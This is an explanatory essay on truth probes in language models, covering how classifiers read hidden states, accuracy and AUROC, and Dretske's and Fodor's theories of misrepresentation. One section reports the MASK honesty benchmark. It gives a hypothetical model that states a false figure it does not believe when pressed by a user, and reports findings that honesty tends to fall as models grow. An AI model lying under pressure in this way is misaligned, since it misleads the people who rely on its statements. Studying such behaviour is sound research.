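# Accuracy and the Possibility of Error as Conditions on Machine Belief

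## Beliefs, truth probes and the labels they are trained on

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. ChatGPT and similar systems write their replies this way, one word at a time. Researchers can inspect every number the program computes, and since about 2022 several groups have found that a small classifier given only those numbers can often separate true sentences from false ones. Some of these researchers hoped the method would reveal what a model believes. Philosophers and other AI researchers have doubted that it does, partly because such a classifier is usually trained on sentences correctly labeled true or false, so it may detect truth without showing anything about the model's beliefs.

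The doubt is hard to settle when the model is right, because its beliefs (if it has any) then agree with the truth. The doubt becomes pressing when the model is wrong. A state that bore no relation to the truth would hardly count as a belief, yet people often believe false things. Any account of machine belief has to allow for both facts.

### Belief and knowledge

Philosophers use "believe" more broadly than everyday English speakers, for whom "I believe so" often signals doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. This includes many mundane things a person isn't thinking about at the moment, such as there being a mug on the desk. A person believes a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can also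 hope, fear or imagine that a proposition is true.

Belief differs from imagining in its relation to truth. In the usual example, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief*, someone who imagines that snow is black makes no mistake, but someone who believes it does. Truth is in this sense belief's standard of correctness, because a belief presents something as being so and is correct only if it is so. Philosophers disagree about whether this standard comes from a goal of the believer, a function of the mind, or a norm that works like the rules of chess.

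Knowledge, unlike belief, is *factive*, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true. If Ana knows that it is raining in Paris, then it is raining there, but she can believe it is raining when it isn't. To take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), nobody can know that eighty-four is a prime number, however sure they feel. Most accounts also require good support, so a lucky guess about a coin does not count as knowledge. Allan Hazlett argues that "knows" is not a factive verb, because people will say the spectators "knew" the home team would lose even after it came back and won. Most epistemologists treat such talk as exaggeration.

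The difference between knowledge and belief matters for anyone trying to find out what a model believes. A complete list of what a person knows contains no falsehoods, by definition, while a complete list of what they believe would almost certainly contain some. An instrument that returned only truths might produce the first list, but it could not produce the second for anyone with false beliefs.

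### From text to hidden states

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example of a language model given the words "New Orleans is in". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of computations called layers. In each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the list for "Orleans" comes to reflect the "New" before it, and then a small neural network transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list for the final token into a probability for every possible next token. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. To write a longer text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end and repeats the process.

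A *hidden state* is the list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text at one of its layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries. No entry is labelled as standing for "true" or "false", so if the model represents the difference at all, it does so somewhere in the pattern of entries.

The numbers depend on training, which has two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in existing text, and after each attempt an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's settings to make the actual next token more probable. In fine-tuning, people typically rate the model's answers, and further adjustments favour answers like those rated highly.

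In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) raised a worry about pre-training. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but the snow has no beliefs about animals. Similarly, a model's hidden states may carry information about the world, and even represent it, without being beliefs. In a pre-trained model, hidden states serve to help predict text, so a false representation that predicted text well would not be defective. Such representations would therefore lack the standard of correctness that applies to beliefs. On their view, fine-tuning can change this if it rewards truthful answers, so a fine-tuned model might have beliefs even though the pre-trained model had none.

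Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a program that only predicts the next word cannot really know anything. A system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth on some matters as a by-product; a text predictor might do the same. This is a good reason to think that hidden states could track the truth. It does not fully answer the worry about standards, though, because a state can track the truth closely without being defective when it fails to.

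### How a truth probe is made

Economists can draw out people's honest opinions, for instance by paying for accurate forecasts. A language model cannot collect the money, and nobody knows whether money would motivate it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommend examining the model's internal states. The usual tool is a *truth probe*, a small, separate classifier that sorts statements into true and false using only the language model's hidden states. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim in front of them.

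The method for training truth probes has changed little since Marks and Tegmark set it out for Meta's Llama 2 models in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). It begins with a collection of statements, about half of them false. Marks and Tegmark wrote theirs by filling in templates such as "The city of … is in …" and "The Spanish word … means …". They chose simple, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to get right.

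Each statement then receives a *ground-truth label* of "true" or "false" from people or a reference source. The label does not depend on the model, so the statement "The city of Toronto is in Canada" would still have the label "true" even if a model wrongly placed Toronto in the United States.

Next, the researchers run every statement through the model and record a hidden state, normally the one for the last token, because information flows only forwards through a sentence and so only the last position can reflect all of it. In the datasets Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, that token is always the full stop. The choice of layer also matters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues could separate true from false statements about the locations of cities almost perfectly from early layers on, but they could separate arithmetic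 statements such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" well only in much later layers.

Then comes the fitting. One method is logistic regression, which looks for a list of weights *w*, one per entry of the hidden state *h*, such that the formula

p(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *m*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

comes out near 1 for the statements with the label "true" and near 0 for the others. Here *m* is the average hidden state over the training statements, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a *truth direction*, a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate.

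The other method needs no fitting. It averages the hidden states of the true statements and subtracts the average of the false ones to get the truth direction. For example, if hidden states had only two entries, and the true statements averaged (3, 2) and the false ones (1, 2), the direction would be (2, 0) and the midpoint (2, 2). A new statement with hidden state (2.6, 5) lies (0.6, 3) from the midpoint. The dot product of this offset with the direction is 2 × 0.6 + 0 × 3 = 1.2, which is above zero, so the probe classifies the statement as true, with a score of σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77.

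Logistic regression often classifies a little better than the difference of means. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), it was among the most accurate of four kinds of probe, and the difference of means was somewhat less accurate. Marks and Tegmark preferred the difference of means because logistic regression can miss the truth direction they were looking for. If some other feature of the sentences overlaps with truth in the space of hidden states, logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel that feature. They tested this by adding each direction to the hidden states of false translations and measuring how the model's choice between "TRUE" and "FALSE" changed. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, with probes trained on the city statements, the difference of means moved the model's output 77 per cent of the way to its output for true translations, while the logistic-regression direction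 moved it 13 per cent. High accuracy evidently does not guarantee that a probe has found something the model uses.

The last step is to test the probe on statements it was not fitted to. Marks and Tegmark set aside a random fifth of each set for this, and also tested each probe on entirely different topics.

A probe can pass the test by following either the ground-truth label or the model's presumed belief, because the statements are easy and the two agree on nearly all of them. Marks and Tegmark also concede that their simple sentences cannot distinguish truth from a property like "commonly believed". They did find evidence against the idea that the probe merely detects probable text, since probes that they trained to tell likely from unlikely wording did worse than chance on sets where the true sentences tend to be improbable. But *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026)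 still lists coherence and likelihood among the things that its truth probes might be tracking instead of belief. Separating truth from belief requires a *diagnostic item*, a statement or question on which the truth and the model's supposed belief differ, and the standard recipe is designed to leave such items out.

### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy, one of two measures of success that recur in this literature, is the share of statements that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies the statements scored 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 correctly and the other two incorrectly, so its accuracy is 60 per cent. Accuracy depends on the cut-off and on the mix of statements. A probe that classified every statement as true would have an accuracy of 90 per cent on a set where 90 per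 cent of the statements are true.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The five statements above make 3 × 2 = 6 true-false pairs. The probe orders all of them correctly except the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but ranks the false statements above the true ones. Halving all five scores puts every one below 0.5, so the probe classifies every statement as false and its accuracy drops to 40 per cent. Its AUROC is still 0.83 because the order has not changed.

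Such shifts occur in practice. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained a probe on plain sentences and then applied it to text in a chat format. The probe's direction carried over, but its scores shifted by a constant amount, so the paper reports differences between scores rather than the scores themselves.

A probe with a high AUROC can still make many errors. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction in Qwen3-32B, from four sets of 354 statements, and applied it unchanged in 15 models. On 200 new statements, the AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00, with a median of 0.96. But at a cut-off that let through only 1 per cent of the false statements, the median share of true statements that passed was one half.

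### The truth, the internal state and the answer

A model's answer may match neither the facts nor the model's hidden state. The official US poverty rate for 2020 was 11.4 per cent. Suppose a model's hidden state favours 13 per cent, and a user asks the model to write a press release for a politician who wants to boast of success. The model writes "8 per cent". The facts, the hidden state and the answer can all differ like this only when a question has more than two possible answers, because on a true-or-false question at least two of them must agree.

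The poverty figure comes from Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of honesty in language models. They call a model inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and count it as lying when its statement under pressure differs from its belief. The imaginary model above did both. If it had written "13 per cent", it would have made an honest mistake. Across 27 real models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). A test that only marks answers right or wrong would not have separated accuracy from honesty.

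Ren and colleagues, however, took a model's belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say something else, and did not look at hidden states. This is closer to the dispositional view in philosophy, on which believing is a matter of how one tends to act and speak, whatever goes on inside. Research with probes fits better with the representational view, on which a belief is something stored in the mind that plays a certain role there. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same model.

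A truth probe trained on correct labels might score the statement "The US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%" higher than the same statement with 13%, even though we supposed that the model believes the 13% figure. The probe may have learned to detect the truth without detecting the model's mistake, or our supposition may be wrong and the model had the right figure inside it all along. To decide between these explanations, we need evidence about the model's internal state other than the probe's score.

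Calling a hidden state a belief raises two questions. The first is how accurate the state must be, and on which questions. It might match the truth no more often than chance, nine times in ten, or only on easy topics. Herrmann and Levinstein, for example, require reasonable accuracy on suitable questions, the *accuracy condition*. The second is whether the state must have a *capacity for misrepresentation*, meaning that it could represent something falsely, whether or not it ever does. Some theories of meaning have trouble allowing for this possibility, a difficulty philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a probe were right about every statement, it would be hard to tell whether the state it reads could be false.

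## Dretske's bacterium and Fodor's horse: how a state can be about something and still be wrong

The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that beliefs develop out of the ordinary kind of information that tracks in the snow carry. His book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) begins with tracks, gauges and ringing telephones and tries to build from them an account of minds. He wanted the account to be *naturalistic*, which means that it explains why a state is about something without using words such as "means", "refers" or "intends". Error was the hardest part to explain, because the information that tracks carry is never false.

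### Information that cannot be false

In a summary of the book, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave his definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F exactly when

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given the needle's position, the probability that there is petrol left is 1. Because of *k*, the signal must add something to what the receiver knew, and one signal can carry different information to different people. If a chess player knows that a knight is on one of two squares, she learns where it is when she learns that it is not on the first. To someone who hasn't narrowed it down to those two squares, the signal carries only the information that the knight is not on the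 first.

The connection has to be lawful. If two strangers' telephones always rang at the same moments by coincidence, neither ring would carry information about who was calling the other stranger.

Dretske insisted on a probability of exactly 1 because lower thresholds have odd consequences. If 0.9 were enough, a signal that made it 0.91 probable that a ball is red, and equally probable that it is heavy, would carry both pieces of information. But if colour and weight were independent, the probability of both would be only about 0.83, so the signal would not carry the information that the ball is red and heavy. Information could also be lost in copying, because a 0.91-reliable copy of a 0.91-reliable original could fall below the threshold. And any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. Someone who draws a ball blindly from a bag of 94 red and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

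Information in this sense cannot be false. A signal carries the information that *s* is F only if it leaves no chance that *s* is not F, so if *s* is not F, the signal did not carry that information. Dretske accepted this, remarking that misinformation is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

Gauges can stick. Dretske replied to this objection that every judgement about information takes some things for granted, such as an unbroken spring and sound electrical leads. He called these the *channel conditions*. When a gauge sticks at half full and the tank runs dry, a channel condition has failed, and the needle carries no information about the petrol, rather than the false information that the tank is half full.

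This suits knowledge, which is factive, and Dretske defined perceptual knowledge as belief caused by information. But he thought of beliefs as representations inside the head, and he held that such representations must be able to misrepresent the world. So he needed to explain how states that can be false could arise from states that cannot.

### The cow on a dark night

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher then at MIT, argued that Dretske had not found one. He thought the difficulty affected every *causal theory*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, such theories start from the idea that thoughts of dogs are about dogs because dogs cause them. But a cause must exist to have an effect, so if a state is about its cause, it seems the state can have a content only when that content is true.

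The natural repair is to say that a state means whatever usually causes it, not whatever causes it on a given occasion. Horses usually cause a certain state in a person's head, which we can call HORSE. If she sees a cow in a field one dark night and HORSE occurs, we would say she has made a mistake. Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) calls such occurrences "wild". The repaired theory counts this one as false, because HORSE means *horse* and a cow caused it.

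Fodor argued that the repair fails, because cows on dark nights cause HORSE too. (He put the argument in letters; horses and cows are the animals in the version that became standard.) Suppose that horses cause 97 of every 100 occurrences of HORSE and cows on dark nights cause the other 3. Then "horse" fits 97 occurrences, while "horse or cow on a dark night" fits all 100. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, HORSE means *horse or cow on a dark night*. But then the woman at the field made no mistake, since what she saw was one or the other. A donkey, a drug or an electrode in the brain might also cause HORSE, and each would enter its meaning in the same way, until no possible error was left. This is the *disjunction problem*, named after the logician's word for an "or" statement. (A truth direction that some false sentences also trigger raises the same question, since it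 may stand for truth and sometimes err, or stand for something broader that those sentences share.)

Dretske himself had ruled out avoiding this problem by counting only the causes a person has actually met. He considered someone who lives on a planet with both H2O and XYZ, an imaginary liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, and who learns the word "water" only from XYZ. He concluded that her concept covers both liquids, because H2O would have produced the same response had she come across it. This means that what would have happened counts as well as what did, and Fodor used that point against Dretske's own account of error.

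### The learning period

Dretske's account of error relied on learning. He compared brain states to the symbols on a map. A patch of blue ink means that there is water at a certain place because map-makers gave blue patches the job of carrying that information. If a careless map-maker prints one in the middle of a desert, it still means that there is water there, because it belongs to a type with that job, and so it is false.

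Dretske thought that brain states acquire functions when people learn concepts, without anyone assigning those functions. To teach a child what a bird is, an adult shows the child birds and other things and corrects her until some structure in her head responds consistently to the information that something is a bird. The teacher makes sure this information is available during the lessons. Later the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The aeroplane has set off a structure that developed to carry information about birds, so the child has a false belief.

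Everything that is water also contains oxygen atoms, so a child who learns "water" from samples of water has seen only samples that contain oxygen atoms. The lessons alone don't settle which concept she has acquired. Dretske proposed testing her on things such as rust and air, which contain oxygen atoms but aren't water. If she doesn't call them water, her internal structure is sensitive to water. Rust and air are diagnostic items because they separate two properties that always went together during training.

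Fodor called the appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He doubted that learning ends at a definite point, after which a child's mistakes stop being part of the lesson and count as false. He also pointed out that the account covers only what people learn. If some ideas are innate, as Fodor thought, the account doesn't explain how they could be false.

Fodor's main argument grants Dretske that learning ends sharply and that only horses cause HORSE during the lessons. Afterwards, a cow on a dark night causes it. If the same cow had turned up on the same sort of night during the lessons, it would presumably have caused HORSE then too, because by assumption such cows are enough to cause it. So the lessons connected HORSE with *horse or cow on a dark night*, even though no cow appeared in them. The later cow therefore falls within the meaning of HORSE, and the child is right about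 it.

Dretske could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child about the cow but not about a horse. This separates the two cases, but it makes the content of HORSE depend on what the teacher meant to teach rather than on which things HORSE correlates with. Fodor thought that neither he nor Dretske could accept this. It abandons the principle of Dretske's theory, and it explains the meaning of one person's thoughts by the intentions of another, whose thoughts also need explaining.

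The encyclopedia treats the lack of a clear end to learning as a fairly technical objection, and Dretske's account does seem able to survive it, because many useful distinctions have vague boundaries. The argument about the cow that never appeared in training is much more serious. It shows that an error-free training record does not fix what a state means if training left out a kind of case that would have triggered the state.

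### The magnetic bacterium

The teacher supplied a purpose, and purposes do seem to make error possible. A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero when there is a voltage across them. People know what a voltmeter is for, so they take the reading to mean "no voltage" rather than "no voltage or corroded terminals", and therefore to be wrong. Fodor contrasted this with a coin in someone's pocket, whose diameter changes slightly with the temperature of the air and of the person's body. The coin isn't for measuring anything, so it would be silly to say that it really measures the air temperature and that body heat makes it err, or the other way round.

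The voltmeter's purpose comes from the people who built it, however, so a naturalistic theory cannot start there. In *Misrepresentation* (1986), Dretske looks for a purpose that nobody intended. As Feser (2010) recounts, he starts with *natural signs*, which reliably indicate things because those things typically cause them in a law-like way, as spots on the face indicate measles. Natural signs cannot be false, because spots that come from something else don't mean measles. Dretske then adds *functional meaning*. Roughly, a device's state means that the world is a certain way if the device has the function of indicating how the world is, and performs this function partly by being in that state when the world is that way. A broken device keeps its function, so its states can be false.

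Some bacteria seem to have such a device. They contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field like compass needles. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward towards the north, so a bacterium that follows it north also swims down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would harm it. In the southern hemisphere the slope is reversed, and the bacteria there swim south, which also takes them down. The magnet is useful to a bacterium only because it leads to water with little oxygen.

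In Dretske's example, this arrangement breaks down when someone carries a southern bacterium to the northern hemisphere. The bacterium keeps swimming south, which there means upwards, and dies in the oxygen. A bar magnet held near a northern bacterium, pointing the opposite way to the Earth's field, can also draw it up to the surface.

Whether the bacterium's magnet has misrepresented the location of safe water depends on what its function is. If its function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, it has misrepresented, because near the bar magnet it indicates the wrong direction. But one could equally say that its function is to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field. In that case it has worked perfectly, since it lined up with the field that was there, even though that field no longer led to safety.

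Neither the bacterium's needs nor its evolutionary past settles what its magnet represents. The bacterium needs water with little oxygen, but an organ whose only function is to register magnetism could meet that need, provided that magnetic direction and low oxygen go together where it lives. The ancestors that survived had magnets that pointed along the field and therefore also towards safe water, and both descriptions explain their survival equally well.

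The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* describes a barbell-shaped bacterium, found in a marine pond in Falmouth, Massachusetts, that swims south in response to high oxygen, although other magnetic bacteria in the northern hemisphere swim north. Its magnet presumably registers the field as well as theirs do. Whether the bacterium gets anything wrong still depends on what the magnet is for.

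Dretske concluded that the bacterium is too simple to give a clear case of misrepresentation, and he asked what a more complicated creature would need. He first added a second way of detecting the same thing. Someone can recognise an oak by its leaves in summer and by its bark in winter. If both produce the same internal state, that state cannot have the function of indicating leaves, because in winter it occurs without them. Nor can it have the function of indicating bark, because in summer the leaves produce it. Both are signs of an oak, so the state seems to be about oaks. The bacterium has only its magnet, so there is no similar reason to say that its state is about anything beyond the magnetic field.

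A critic can still say that the state indicates *oak leaves or oak bark*, which would bring back the disjunction problem. Dretske therefore added learning. A creature that can learn will pick up new signs of oaks, such as acorns or a label on the trunk, and may drop old ones. No fixed list of signs triggers the state over the creature's lifetime, but the state stays connected to oaks. If the state has one function throughout, it must be to indicate oaks, so a plastic leaf that triggers it produces an error.

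In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske gave learning a larger part. As Stich describes the account, an internal state C indicates some condition F but at first has no effect on a movement M. Through conditioning, C comes to cause M *because* C indicates F. C then has the function of indicating F, and it counts as a belief, or at least a rudimentary one. For example, a bird eats a bitter orange butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids orange butterflies. A state in its head that previously only occurred when bitter butterflies were around now causes it to avoid them. The bird learned this from the consequences of eating, so no teacher had to intend anything.

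This removes Fodor's complaint about the teacher's intentions, but how far it removes the rest is less clear. Suppose a harmless butterfly with the same markings flies past, and the bird avoids it. Either the state means *bitter butterfly* and the bird is wrong, or it means *butterfly with those markings* and the bird is right. Learning new signs over time rules out some readings, especially those on which the state is about a surface feature, such as a particular smell or magnetic field. It does not obviously rule out a reading that covers both kinds of butterfly, since the bird cannot tell them apart.

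These are separate problems, and a theory that solves one may fail at the other. Philosophers call the choice between the oxygen and the magnetic field the *distality problem*, because it concerns how far out in the world a state's content lies. The choice between *horse* and *horse or cow* is the *disjunction problem*. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, examined 8 basic theories that define content purely in terms of causes and probabilities, together with 240 combinations of them. Some solved the disjunction problem and some solved the distality problem, but none solved both.

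### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

In 1984 Fodor favoured an appeal to natural purposes, and he openly acknowledged a difficult consequence. If HORSE means whatever causes it when the mechanisms that produce it are working normally, then HORSE is always true when they are working normally, and only beliefs with an abnormal origin could be false. This is hard to accept, since misleading evidence leads people in perfect health and good light to believe false things every day. Fodor thought philosophers should accept this consequence if a workable theory required it.

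He soon found a cheaper option. *Psychosemantics* (1987) introduced the theory of *asymmetric dependence*, and the title essay of *A Theory of Content* (1990) refined it. The theory makes no appeal to purposes, lessons or normal conditions. Applied to HORSE, and following the encyclopedia's statement of it, HORSE means *horse* if:

1. it is a law that horses cause HORSE;
2. whenever something other than a horse causes HORSE, its power to do so depends on the power of horses to cause HORSE, and the power of horses does not depend on it in return;
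3. this dependence holds at the present time, and is not just a matter of how things came about.

If horses no longer caused HORSE in this woman, cows on dark nights would not cause it either, because they do so only by looking like horses. But if she had a torch and could tell that the cows were cows, horses would still cause HORSE. The cows' power to cause HORSE depends on the horses' power to do so, and not the reverse, so under this definition HORSE means *horse* and the woman at the field was wrong. The rival reading, *horse or cow on a dark night*, fails for the same reason, since the law connecting HORSE with that mixed group holds only because horses cause HORSE.

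The third condition, about the present time, deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so earlier. Without this condition, the bell's effect would seem to depend on the food's, and salivation would look like a thought about food. But once the dog has learned to respond to the bell, breaking the link between food and salivation does not immediately break the link between the bell and salivation.

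An advantage of the theory is that it also accounts for thoughts of horses that are caused by other things but aren't mistakes. A saddle may make someone think of horses, and so may a question about what knights rode. These causal links also depend on the one between horses and HORSE, so they don't change what HORSE means. Fodor calls this stability of meaning across varied causes *robustness*.

Critics have asked why the dependence should hold. The obvious explanation, that cows cause HORSE because HORSE means *horse* and the woman mistook a cow for one, assumes the meaning that the theory is supposed to explain. A defender can answer that the theory only has to state the dependence without using words like "means", and does not have to say what produces it. The defender can add that the likeness between a cow and a horse in the dark is a fact about shapes and eyes, not about meaning. The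 critics still have a point, because HORSE is presumably some pattern of activity in the brain, and there is no evident reason why every other cause of that pattern should depend on horses. An electrode in the right place might produce the pattern directly, and could still do so if horses no longer could. A defender could exclude causes that bypass the senses, but would have to justify the exclusion without appealing to meaning.

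Look-alikes raise another problem for Fodor's theory. People used the word "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which for a long time nobody could tell apart. If either mineral had stopped causing thoughts of jade, the other would have stopped too. Each connection depends on the other, so the thoughts cannot mean *jadeite* or *nephrite*. They cannot mean *jade*, the class containing both, because the connection with jade and the connections with the two minerals also depend on each other. The theory therefore assigns the thoughts no meaning. Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, generalises the point: two ordinary properties may each have a lawful connection with the same symbol. The definition states only a sufficient condition for meaning, so Fodor can say that thoughts of jade get their meaning in some other way, but this weakens the theory's claim to explain how minds represent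 the world.

The bacterium's problem also arises for Fodor's horse. Horses cause HORSE only through the patterns they produce on the eye. If horses changed their looks overnight, they would stop causing HORSE, but the old patterns would still cause it. Horses' power to cause HORSE therefore seems to depend on the patterns' power to cause it, which would make HORSE about patterns on the eye. The usual reply, which is close to Dretske's argument from several routes, is that there is no single such pattern, because horses look, sound and smell different from every angle. According to the encyclopedia, this may not be enough. If each pattern is connected with HORSE separately, one can break any of these connections and leave the others in place, so there may be no basic law on which everything else depends.

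According to the encyclopedia, there is no general agreement on how to separate the causes that fix a state's content from its other causes. It is still hard to explain why a state that cows sometimes cause can mean "horse" rather than "horse or cow". Another remaining problem is that a theory may rely too much on the meanings it set out to explain.

### Always wrong and never wrong

These theories disagree about what fixes content, but they all rely on some connection that holds when things go right, such as the lessons or the law about horses. They differ over how much success they require. In a 1999 theory that the encyclopedia describes, the philosopher Robert Rupert proposed that a symbol for a natural kind refers to the kind that causes it most efficiently, meaning the kind that sets it off in the largest share of encounters. In the encyclopedia's example, a creature meets three kinds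 of thing. The first sets off a symbol in 4 of 6 encounters, the second in 3 of 3 and the third in 1 of 4. The symbol therefore refers to the second kind, even though the first has caused it more often. This means 5 of its 8 occurrences were errors, so on Rupert's theory a state can be about something and still be wrong most of the time.

Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, thinks that a state could even be wrong every time. She suggests that there may be no colours in the world, only surfaces that reflect light in various ways, in which case our experiences of colour are always mistaken in the same way. She argues only that this is a live possibility, and that theories like Dretske's and Fodor's have difficulty allowing for it, since they explain what an experience represents by a connection with the real thing. If there has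 never been any red, it is hard to see how an experience could have come to represent red. Fodor might say that a law can connect a state with a property that nothing has, as there might be a law about how people would respond to unicorns if there were any. But that reply depends heavily on laws about what has never happened, and it does not help a theory that relies on learning from examples.

A state can represent something without ever having been wrong. Dretske's 1988 book, which Egan quotes in *How to Think about Mental Content*, locates representation in "the power to misrepresent, the capacity to get things wrong", and so requires only the capacity for error. A fuel gauge that has always worked has the same function as one that has just stuck, and its reading would have been false if it had stuck too. Similarly, the second condition of Fodor's definition concerns what holds if something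 other than a horse causes HORSE, and it does not require that anything ever has.

Suppose two children learn the concept *bird* from the same teacher. One later sees an aeroplane and takes it for a bird. The other grows up on an island where no aeroplane ever passes, and she never calls anything a bird that is not one. If the first child's belief was false, the second child's would also have been false had an aeroplane flown over, so her state can misrepresent in the same way despite its perfect record. Because her record cannot reveal this capacity, someone would have to show her an aeroplane, or know enough about what goes on in her head to predict what she would do. They would also need a reason to say that the resulting state was about birds and not about *birds or aeroplanes*.

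## Three proposals on accuracy and error: Harding, Herrmann and Levinstein, Yetman

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, starts from a hypothetical mistake by BERT, a language model from Google. BERT is judging whether English sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT took "waltzes" for a verb. This suggestion makes sense only if some state inside BERT can represent a word as a verb when it is in fact a noun.

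### Explaining a model's mistakes

Harding considers a task, the inputs that make it up, and some property of those inputs, such as the part of speech of a word. The model's hidden states represent the property if they meet three criteria:

1. *Information*: the hidden states carry information about the property.
2. *Use*: the model uses this information to perform the task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: it is possible, at least in principle, for a hidden state to misrepresent the property for some input.

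Philosophers disagree about the details, and she offers these criteria as building blocks that different theories can adapt, not as a strict definition.

Harding includes the third because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes, partly in the hope of correcting the failures. If a model uses information about parts of speech, this helps explain why it judges sentences well. When it judges one badly, a likely cause is that it represented a word wrongly. She draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who thinks that a representation is correct or incorrect relative to something the system has learned or been selected to do. On this view, a hidden state is incorrect if the rest of the model, working as usual, processes the input as though it had a property it lacks. This usually makes the output worse, but not always.

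Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it at all. BERT's hidden states must generally carry information about parts of speech before one of them can be wrong about "waltzes". Such errors are possible because Harding's notion of information is statistical and allows exceptions. Dretske's notion does not, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that equating representation with information in his sense would therefore rule out misrepresentation.

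Harding also describes a test for misrepresentation. A researcher trains several probes to read parts of speech from BERT's hidden states, then alters the sentence's hidden state until the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. The alteration should barely change the outputs of probes for other properties, since otherwise a change in one of those properties might explain any effect. BERT then finishes its computation from the altered state. If it now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word. If the probability doesn't change, the mistake came from somewhere else.

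The criterion requires only that errors be possible, but the test detects actual errors, so a researcher has to look for inputs on which the model fails. The test also depends on someone deciding that "noun" is the right label and that judging grammar is the task. Harding stipulates both to avoid the debate over how a model's states get their meaning. Her stipulation plays the role that the teacher plays in Dretske's account of error. It makes "mistake" precise, but only relative to a task and a property that the researcher has chosen.

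### Accuracy on suitable questions

Herrmann and Levinstein focus on belief. They ask whether a model has an internal way of tagging sentences as true or false, perhaps with a degree of confidence, that it uses to work out what to write. They propose four criteria for calling such a tag belief-like. *Accuracy* requires the tag to be right reasonably often. *Coherence* requires it to respect logic and give the same verdict on paraphrases. *Uniformity* requires one method of reading the tag to work across subjects, from cities to arithmetic. *Use* requires the model to rely on the tag as a believer relies on beliefs. Each criterion is a matter of degree.

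The full accuracy condition requires that what a probe reads from the tag be reasonably accurate "on datasets where the LLM is expected to have true beliefs". If the model's beliefs are all-or-nothing, many of its beliefs about the dataset should be true. If they come in degrees, they should do well on a *strictly proper scoring rule*, a way of scoring forecasts that rewards honesty. For example, a forecaster paid by the Brier score might receive 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars for announcing a probability *x* if the event happens, and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Someone who is 70 per cent sure of rain can expect 79 cents if she announces 70 per cent and 75 cents if she announces 90 per cent.

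The main argument for the criterion is that we attribute beliefs to language models partly to explain their impressive performance at many tasks. True beliefs can explain it, just as they help people get what they want. If a model's tag were usually wrong and its errors made no difference to performance, something else would explain the success, and calling the tag a belief would add nothing. This argument concerns what is useful to an interpreter, and it does not show that a mostly false set of beliefs is impossible.

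The American philosopher Donald Davidson did argue for something close to that. He imagined someone trying to interpret a speaker whose language is completely unknown to him. The interpreter must start by assuming that she is right about most things, or he cannot connect her words with the world. This assumption is the *principle of charity*. Lepore (1998) explains in *Conceptual schemes* that Davidson thought the causes of beliefs help to fix what the beliefs are about, so a successful interpreter must find that the speaker's beliefs are largely true. If so, no set of mostly false states could be a set of beliefs.

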